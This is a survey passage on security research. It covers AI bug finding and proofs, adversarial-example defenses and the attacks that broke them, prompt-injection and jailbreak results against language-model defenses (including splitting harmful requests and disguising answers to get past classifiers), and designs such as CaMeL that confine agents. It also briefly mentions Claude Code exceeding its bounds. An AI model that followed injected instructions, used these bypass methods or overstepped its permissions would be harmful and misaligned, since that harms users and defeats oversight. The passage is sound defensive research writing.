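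The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, far too many for a person to read, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, because a false statement about a program cannot be proved. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML.

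These results have definite limits:

- **Coverage.** The proofs cover the parts of a library that its test programs use. An application may call other functions, or call the same ones in a different way.
- **Environment.** The programs ran on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few computers use. They had one thread and a fixed amount of memory. The same library compiled for a laptop is a different set of instructions.
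- **Property.** A program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer, or give the right answer to someone who should not have it.

The limit on properties also means that Claude did not simply do the same work as the seL4 project hundreds of times faster. That kernel's developers proved that its code does what a detailed specification says, which is much stronger than proving that it doesn't crash. Claude has also produced some proofs of the stronger kind, including one that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for that compression format.

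The limit on processors is starting to ease. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. The project used AI models guided by human experts, and so far it has been demonstrated on one program.

People who work on verification mostly welcome proofs becoming easier to produce but are wary of what others will conclude from them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part is now choosing what to prove and how to model the world around the program. A checker confirms that a proof matches its specification, but it can't detect that the specification leaves out something important. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but takes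 little confidence from the label "formally verified", since people mean very different things by it. These problems matter less than usual for the property Anthropic chose, "The program never crashes or misuses memory", because it is short and hardly anyone would dispute that a library should satisfy it.

### Can AI find all the bugs?

The same models have revived the oldest approach, finding and fixing individual bugs. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries in February 2026. Mozilla used the model on Firefox and fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed another 271 in Firefox 150, released in April.

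Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes from this that Firefox's defects are "finite" and that defenders can now find them all. For years browser companies had aimed only to make exploits expensive, because finding every bug seemed impossible. A skilled person could find bugs that automated tools missed, which favored attackers, who could spend months looking for just one. Mozilla believes AI is closing that gap. It had seen no kind of bug that people could find and the model couldn't, nor any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

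Any fixed program has a finite number of defects, so finding all of Firefox's depends on whether its code stays unchanged for long enough. The number of vulnerabilities in the code is roughly *r*λ, where *r* is the rate at which developers add them and λ is the average time each one survives. AI search shortens λ. If λ fell from four years to six months, the number of vulnerabilities would drop by seven-eighths, but it would reach zero only if developers also stopped adding new ones. They could lower *r* as well by using the model to check each change before release.

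Commenters on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) raised several objections. One noted that the 271 came from an initial evaluation, so later searches would probably find more. Another asked whether Mozilla was changing its development process to prevent similar bugs, since otherwise it would soon be patching them again. A third rejected the whole approach of finding and patching bugs, arguing that every harder look at software has turned up more of them, and recommended designing programs along with proofs of their correctness. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a similar case, though Galois is a formal methods company and has a commercial interest in the argument.

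Mozilla accepts part of this. It says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust would address only some kinds of vulnerability. It also warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and new bugs could appear as fast as models find them.

Attackers have access to similar models. Rescorla's 2004 case against bug hunting depended on two people rarely finding the same bug. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same public code, they will presumably find many of the same bugs, and fixing those bugs is worth much more than he estimated, provided defenders do it first. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in over a thousand open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed about 91%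 as real, though only 62% as serious. Thousands remain for people to check, report and repair, and *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) relays Anthropic's view that this work is the new bottleneck.

A patch protects only those who install it. Schneier agrees that the technology favors defenders if they can get patches to users quickly. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but much other software does not.

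For example, if researchers found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, many administrators would each have to install the fix. The fix would also show attackers where the flaw was, and an AI model might help them build a working exploit before most sites had updated.

Defenders would have to win this race for every serious flaw, and AI search will find more of them, at least until the backlog shrinks. A company that has removed a whole class of bugs doesn't face the race for that class.

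### How the software approaches compare

| Approach | What it achieved | Cost | How well it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing bugs by hand | A slow decline in OpenBSD's old vulnerabilities | Expert labor for as long as the code changes | Each fix lasts, but new code adds bugs |
| Finding bugs with AI | 271 fixes in one version of Firefox | Cheap searches, then much checking and patching | Too early to say |
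| Exploit mitigations | Attacks on Linux and browsers now often need several bugs | Little or no slowdown for the common ones | Attackers found ways past each one |
| Memory tagging | Protects existing code without a rewrite | New chips | Public kernel exploit on the M5 after eight months |
| Confinement | Would have contained about 70% of the worst browser bugs in one study | 9 to 13% more memory for Site Isolation, and years of engineering | Well, with regular repairs to the boundary |
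| Memory-safe languages | Android's memory bugs fell from 223 to about 36 a year | Training and tools for mixing languages | Very well so far, outside unsafe code |
| Proof | No crashes on inputs under 64 megabytes in 239 test programs | 20 person-years for seL4, a few weeks for Claude's simpler proofs | As long as the code and the model of its surroundings stay accurate |

The rows don't measure the same thing, and Android's results come from Google, which has unusual resources and a strong interest in Rust. Still, removing bugs has clearly been more durable than mitigating them. Mitigations weakened as attackers gained skill or computing power, but a use-after-free that the compiler rejects never gets into the program, so even a better attacker can't exploit it.

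The more durable approaches all took years. Memory-safe languages existed for decades before one suited operating systems, and Android needed about five years to see most of the benefit. During that time, Android users depended on patches, mitigations and sandboxes, and the CrabbyAVIF overflow suggests that they will still need them.

Memory corruption was also an unusually good target because engineers can define a bad memory access precisely enough for a compiler, a processor or a proof checker to identify one in any program. Most other bugs have no such definition. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which a program breaks the implicit rules of its design, for example by showing one customer another's invoices. These bugs rarely cause a crash or anything else an automated tool would detect. To rule them out, someone first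 has to write down what the program is supposed to do.

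## Training models to resist attack, 2013 to 2026

Developers train neural networks to recognize cats in photographs because nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph a picture of a cat. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers show it labeled photographs and change the numbers until it gets most of the labels right. When the network makes a mistake, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

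Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that an image network could misclassify a picture after a change so slight that people would hardly notice it. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error. The altered picture could also fool another network trained on different pictures. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

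A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. Many tiny changes to an input, each pushing the output in the same direction, add up to a large change in the output. This would explain why one altered picture can fool different networks, and it gave researchers a fast way to produce adversarial examples. Goodfellow and his colleagues also added such examples to a network's training data, an early form of what is now called adversarial training.

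This weakness seems much less severe in people. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an attacker can often reduce a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing, even on tasks where the network normally outperforms people.

### Defenses that failed

Researchers proposed many defenses, and three studies between 2017 and 2020 tested 32 of them with stronger attacks. Thirty failed at least partly.

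Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. One method trained a network that reads handwritten digits to put adversarial examples in a category of their own. It caught 98.5% of the attacks prepared for an unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected network directly, they succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more. The best method added randomness to the network. On small color photographs, this forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

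The original tests were misleading for fairly simple reasons. Most of the papers used weak attacks and did not account for an attacker who knew about the defense. Some tested only on handwritten digits, where several methods worked much better than they did on photographs. The designers of seven of the ten methods would not release their code even on request, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those methods to test them.

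In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted, and circumvented six completely and one partly. By then, most designers had tested their defenses against stronger attacks. These attacks follow a gradient, the direction of change to the image that increases the network's error fastest, and all seven failed defenses interfered with it. Some rounded off the image's colors or added randomness, and others put the image through a very long chain of calculations.

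The attacks then had no useful gradient to follow, but the adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found most of them by approximating the gradient. Against one randomized defense, they carried out a more thorough attack that its designers had dismissed as computationally "impossible", and the network's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether these tests had produced better defenses. They chose 13 recent defenses that covered a wide range of ideas and circumvented them all. Most had not made the network any more robust.

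Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximize a quantity that measured success poorly, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single attack would have beaten all 13 defenses, and the team concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

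### Why adversarial training lasted

The two defenses that survived the 2018 study both used adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had developed the stronger of the two. Ordinary training looks for the network settings, *θ*, that make the average error on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for the settings that make the average worst-case error small:

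min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*δ* ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *L* is the network's error and E is the average over all images. The attacker adds a change *δ* from a set *S* of permitted changes. For example, *S* might allow each color value to move by up to 3% of its range. The attacker chooses *δ* to maximize the error inside the brackets, and the defender adjusts the network to minimize the average of that maximum. At each step of training, the computer searches for the most damaging permitted change to each image, then adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly.

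The method depends on the search finding a change close to the worst possible one. Mądry and colleagues couldn't prove that it does, but they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on several images and got nearly the same error each time. If much worse changes existed, this kind of search would be unlikely to find them.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported that, under the strongest attacks it tested, its network for handwritten digits was right 89% of the time and its network for small color photographs 46% of the time. Athalye and colleagues confirmed the result for photographs, measuring 47%. The most successful defense of the period therefore still failed on more than half of the photographs under attack, while an ordinary network classifies about 95% of unaltered photographs correctly.

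Adversarial training lasted because its designers specified exactly what the attacker could do and trained models against the strongest attack they knew. Training against weaker attacks produced weaker defenses. For example, one team combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding colors and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, because the network had been trained against an attack that worked poorly on the new encoding.

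Adversarial training needs larger networks and gives only limited protection against changes outside the set *S*. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) describes the method as still robust in tests. However, it scales poorly to large models, its protection does not carry over from one kind of attack to another, and it makes networks less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### How developers harden language models

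One of the main ways developers harden language models is to train them to refuse harmful requests. They usually do this by giving the model many examples and rewarding the responses that people or other models rate as better.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's standing instructions take priority over the user's, which take priority over any in the web pages or emails the model reads. An early related idea dates from 2022, when prompt injections succeeded about 31% of the time against undefended models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Sandoval (2026), in *Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today*, recalls that the more capable models were easier to fool, because an injection exploits the same instruction-following skill that makes a model useful.

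Sandoval's team put markers around the user's text and trained models to ignore any instructions between them. In the smaller GPT-3 models, this training made attacks that tried to change the model's task almost always fail. But an attacker who could forge the markers could defeat the scheme, and training the largest models this way was expensive. Sandoval still considers such training a useful layer of defense, but no longer hopes it could be enough by itself.

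In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) call the protection an instruction hierarchy provides "probabilistic at best". They compare relying on it to building a defense on a processor that usually, but not always, refuses to run data as code.

Finally, developers add classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block anything that looks harmful. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model.

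None of this is adversarial training in Mądry's sense. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why that method is hard to transfer to text. A small change to a picture shouldn't change its label, so researchers have a natural set *S* of changes to defend against, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. "Harmful" also has no formal definition that a computer could maximize, and text doesn't allow the tiny steps that make a search over images efficient. The best attacks often come from people. Developers therefore train mainly on attacks they already know, an approach that generalized badly for images.

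### Adaptive attacks on twelve defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested the 12 defenses against four kinds of attacker. The first used gradients, as in the attacks on image networks, but they found this unreliable for text. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when its attacks came closer to succeeding. The third was a search program in which a language model repeatedly revised its most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

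Seven of the defenses could be added to different models and tested on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, which simulates an agent working with email, calendars and travel bookings. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded against two models. The standard attack is a fixed text that comes with the benchmark, and the adaptive search had up to 800 attempts per task.

| Added defense | Standard attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini | Normal tasks Gemini completed |
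|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to draw the model's attention to the user's request. The next four defenses are classifiers. MELON runs the agent again with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those actions presumably came from the injected text.

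The other five defenses did no better on their own tests. Three of them, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, train the model against known attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, and the adaptive search reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, and StruQ both failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. RPO, which uses a computer-optimized prompt to block jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time. Data Sentinel checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The attacker learned to redefine the model's task without stopping it from repeating the key, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

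GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Gemini, which suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the added defense. The result also shows that the standard attack is a weak test of defenses. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense added, so a researcher who tested only on this model could have reported a perfect score for any defense.

The number of attempts an attack needs is a more useful measure of these defenses as mitigations. When the search succeeded against an undefended Gemini, it took a median of 13 attempts. PIGuard raised this to 46, the largest increase among the seven defenses, and the two prompting methods raised it to 14. Because the attempts are automated, an extra 33 are hardly an obstacle. PIGuard also blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini completed only about half as many normal tasks.

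People were still the best attackers. Contest participants together broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted. The program broke 69%, but it had only one run at each scenario, whereas hundreds of people usually tried each one. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the defenses, because they did not test every defense the same way. They also left out designs that lock an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail against those designs in most of the scenarios. Such designs restrict the agent from outside the model and also limit the tasks it can do.

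### Why weak tests persisted

Researchers testing language-model defenses repeated mistakes already documented in work on images. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. Most papers used a fixed list of old attacks, and the rest generally used automated attacks not adapted to the defense.

Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks takes little work. A researcher can download attacks that worked on earlier models, run them once and report a success rate near zero. Refuting the result takes much longer, because someone has to study that particular defense and build an attack for it, and the reported rate stands until they do. The attacker has the advantage, as with software bugs. Athalye and colleagues note that a designer has to show that no attack can succeed, but a fixed list lets the designer report a result without showing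 this.

Designers are in the best position to break their own defenses because they know them best, but they also have little incentive to try, since they may have nothing to publish if they succeed. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers try anyway and make it easy for other people to try. In their view, no test can prove that a defense is robust, even if the defense survives it.

Even careful researchers have trouble measuring how well language models resist attack. As Rando and colleagues point out, papers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still miss everything the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable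 to reproduce a result a few months later.

Rando and colleagues recommend returning to narrow, exactly defined problems like those the image researchers studied. They acknowledge the objection that those were toy problems and that the field has finally turned to real security. The objection has some merit, since people attacking an AI agent won't keep to a small, fixed limit on how much they change its input. But the toy problem let researchers find out which defense worked and by how much, and the field has few results as solid for language models.

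### Constitutional classifiers

The strongest evidence for hardening comes from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss, such as high-school chemistry but not how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write a large set of harmless and harmful conversations. The team expands the set by translating and rephrasing the conversations and adding known jailbreak techniques, then trains two classifiers on it. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

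The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. An untrained person trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether the answers were right, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be of limited use to them.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from an ordinary software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised an alarm.

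The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so the more practical version was tested less rigorously.

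For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack a practical system of the 2025 design. In 695,000 queries, the attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities. Four were universal jailbreaks by the half-detail standard, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which worked because the classifier that checked the answer was not given the question.

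The team's solution was a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. Attackers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, including one universal jailbreak that took 100 hours. At the old rate they would have found about four, so this is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence is stronger for a version that needs less compute. Attackers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, compared with about 11 at the old rate, although the team had also changed the questions and the rewards.

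The new design also used about 50% more computing power at first. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues had a lightweight classifier check everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a better one. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. This system needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier and flags only 0.05% of real traffic.

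People attacked the final system for more than 1,700 hours, and none found a jailbreak that got all eight target questions answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. This is impressive for a defense with so little overhead, but the standard is easier for a defense to meet than the half-detail standard. Caution is also warranted because experts working outside the contest found such a jailbreak in the lower-overhead intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools, although no contest participant did.

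The classifiers that Nasr and colleagues easily broke were much smaller than Anthropic's, and the attackers needed only one harmful action per task. People attacking Anthropic's classifier needed long, accurate answers to a whole series of questions, and disguising those answers made them worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one disguise and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may still get bad advice. This advantage probably doesn't extend to prompt injection, because an agent needs little skill to follow an injected instruction such as forwarding an email.

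### A hundred attempts

Some of the best figures for prompt injection are those Anthropic published in May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and around 5 to 6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts.

One can compare these figures with what chance alone would produce. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

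1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is 9.5%. The measured rate is lower, but rounding in Anthropic's figures could explain the difference, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model resists persistent attackers unusually well. If the true rate for one attempt were 0.06%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 5.8%, which matches the measured rate.

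The difference could also be real. Suppose 8% of the benchmark's scenarios have a weakness that each attempt has a 1.25% chance of exploiting, and the other 92% have none. The average success rate for one attempt is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts succeed in only 5.7% of scenarios, because most of the attempts are made in scenarios with no weakness.

These explanations fit the published figures about equally well, but they imply very different success rates for an attacker who makes more attempts. If every attempt has the same 0.06% chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed about 45% of the time. If only 8% of scenarios have a weakness, the rate stops rising at 8%. Both calculations ignore that adaptive attackers learn from their failures, which should raise the rate. Later in 2026, Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of agents, and their results suggest that a larger search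 keeps finding attacks, even on very robust models.

The single-attempt rate is a poor guide to security against an attacker who can try again, since a hundred attempts made success at least 50 times as likely. An attacker may not need to repeat the attack, because many agents can read the same web page. If a million agents read a page with a hidden instruction and the 0.1% rate applied, about a thousand would follow it.

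Rando and colleagues make a related distinction between the average case and the worst case. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that the worst case has barely improved, since a determined attacker can still get harmful answers from most models. The constitutional classifiers are a partial exception, because even skilled attackers needed days to get past them. For prompt injection, the evidence still fits the argument fairly well. The drop from about 31% in 2022 to 0.1% is a huge improvement for the average user, even allowing for the different tests, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of a user whom an attacker targets specifically.

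Hardening also has to cover harmful actions that no attacker asked for. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier decides whether each command may run. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of the cases in which Claude goes further than it should. Because the classifier misses the rest, Anthropic treats it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

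## Limiting AI agents from outside the model, 2023 to 2026

If training cannot make a language model reliably resist prompt injection, developers can still limit what a successful injection can do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early design for this. Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, wanted an assistant that could read his email and act on it, even though any stranger can send him an email.

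Willison's design uses two models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker might have written, and it has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker could take over the quarantined model, so the privileged model must never see the quarantined model's output.

An ordinary program called the controller keeps the privileged and quarantined models apart by passing variable names instead of text. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports only that it is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2.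 It directs the whole task without reading the email. OpenSSH's developers had split their server in a similar way.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted input, so an attacker can still succeed by persuading the user to paste in malicious text.

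### CaMeL

Two years later, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pointed out another weakness in the two-model design and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name.

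With two models, the privileged model plans the steps: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to this plan. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to extract the address, and a hidden instruction can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker. Control-flow integrity has the same gap because it does not protect ordinary data.

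CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) explains the steps in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python. When the program needs the address, it calls the quarantined model, which reads the notes and must return something formatted as an email address.

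A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, that record each value's source and who may read it. Because the address came from the notes, it inherits their label as a possible source of untrusted text. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might allow the email only if the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses. If the recipient is not on the list, the interpreter can prompt the user to approve the message.

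The interpreter is a reference monitor, and neither model is part of the trusted computing base for this check. An attacker who completely controls the quarantined model still can't get the document without the user's approval. Willison considers this much better than a detector that catches 99% of injections, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. The design may also help privacy, since a small model on the user's own computer can read the notes without showing them to the company that runs the larger model.

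*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides evidence that the labels matter more than the division into two models. When CaMeL ran without policies on one model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded, but with the policies on, it blocked every attack. Two other attacks succeeded without policies because the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model then wrote a program that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained, which gave the attacker control of the plan.

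### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Other researchers have found a much larger loss. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured how often three models completed ordinary tasks, and how often they fell for injections that an automated search had optimized against each defense:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
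|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar pattern. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Part of the difference probably comes from the privileged model having to write its program before it sees any results. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at what the tool returns, but CaMeL's privileged model has to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output before the system was reasonably useful. The paper notes that CaMeL's developers had done the same, and describes this as a modest one-time job. GPT-5.4-mini completed twice as many tasks with CaMeL as GPT-4o-mini did, which suggests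 that models that plan better will reduce the difference.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for an undefended agent.

Some of the AutoDojo results challenge the whole approach of limiting agents from outside the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, with no added defense, completed 70.2% of the tasks and fell for 1.8% of the optimized attacks, making it as secure as GPT-5.4-mini with CaMeL and more useful. Based on these numbers alone, a developer would choose the better-trained model and skip the interpreter.

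The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded against Haiku only 0.3% of the time, but optimized attacks succeeded six times as often, which is a reason for caution. Against CaMeL, the optimized attacks did no better than the standard ones on any of the three models, as one would expect of a hard barrier. The comparison is imperfect, however, because optimization also failed to help against two of the undefended models.

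Two attacks succeeded against CaMeL in its developers' own tests, and neither depended on a cleverer search. In one, the user told the assistant to make a payment according to a document the attacker controlled, a case the developers had ruled out of scope. In the other, the assistant quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four separate systems had trouble with the same kinds of cases. When a user asks an agent to do what a document says, no record of where the data came from can show whether the user would have wanted the result.

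Newer systems let the agent react to results as it works, to recover the lost usefulness. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. *Kairos* (2026) enforces its rules where the agent's actions reach the surrounding system. With one model, it completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87.0% for the undefended agent. But injections optimized against Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time, so it offers less protection than CaMeL.

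Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the screen may be part of the attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents, using about 1.9 times the usual number of tokens. An attacker can still put up a fake cookie banner for the agent to click. An added check, in which one model examines the page's code and another examines a screenshot, raised token use to more than six times that of an undefended agent. The two models still had trouble telling fake banners from real ones without also rejecting legitimate pages.

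### Rules from browser security

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an agent around an interpreter. Meta's security engineers proposed a simpler rule in October 2025 that applies to almost any agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is based partly on Chromium's Rule of 2, which also allows only two of three risky properties. In Meta's version, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a single session:

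- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties has to work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, run in a test environment without real data, or send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

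The agent version gives developers less freedom than Chromium's. A Chromium developer can satisfy the rule by rewriting code in a memory-safe language, which reduces risk without changing what the program does. No one has an equivalent fix for language models, so Meta treats every model as vulnerable, and a developer can comply only by removing some of the agent's input, access or ability to act. That can remove the reason for having the agent. People want an email assistant because it reads messages from anyone, has access to their private information and can reply.

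Meta does not present the rule as complete. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and it fails if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also lets an agent change its combination of properties partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent may carry an injection from the web into the second stage, so it must remain unable to communicate from then on.

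In December 2025, Google announced protections for Chrome's built-in agent that borrow a different idea from browser security, keeping websites separate from each other. An agent that reads many sites and acts on all of them undoes much of Site Isolation's protection, because an instruction on one page could send the agent to the user's bank or webmail.

For each task, Chrome keeps one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. The browser does not show the model content from other sites, even when a permitted page embeds it. Before the agent can add a site, a component isolated from untrusted web content must approve the site as relevant to the task. Chrome also asks the user before certain sensitive steps, such as making a purchase.

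With these limits, an agent comparing recipes and filling a basket at a supermarket's website would have no access to the user's email. The browser can strictly enforce the sets of sites the agent may read or write to, but someone or something has to choose those sites, and whether a site is "relevant to the task" is a matter of judgment. The agent can also carry information from any site it reads to any site it may write to. If strangers can read what it posts on a site, that may be enough for an attacker to obtain the information.

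### What Anthropic learned from its products

Anthropic's May 2026 article describes how several kinds of limits worked in products in daily use. Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or connected to the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated.

Most requests were presumably harmless, and even an attentive user would have approved them, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Willison had warned in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They were watching for the agent to go off course, which requires them to recognize when it has.

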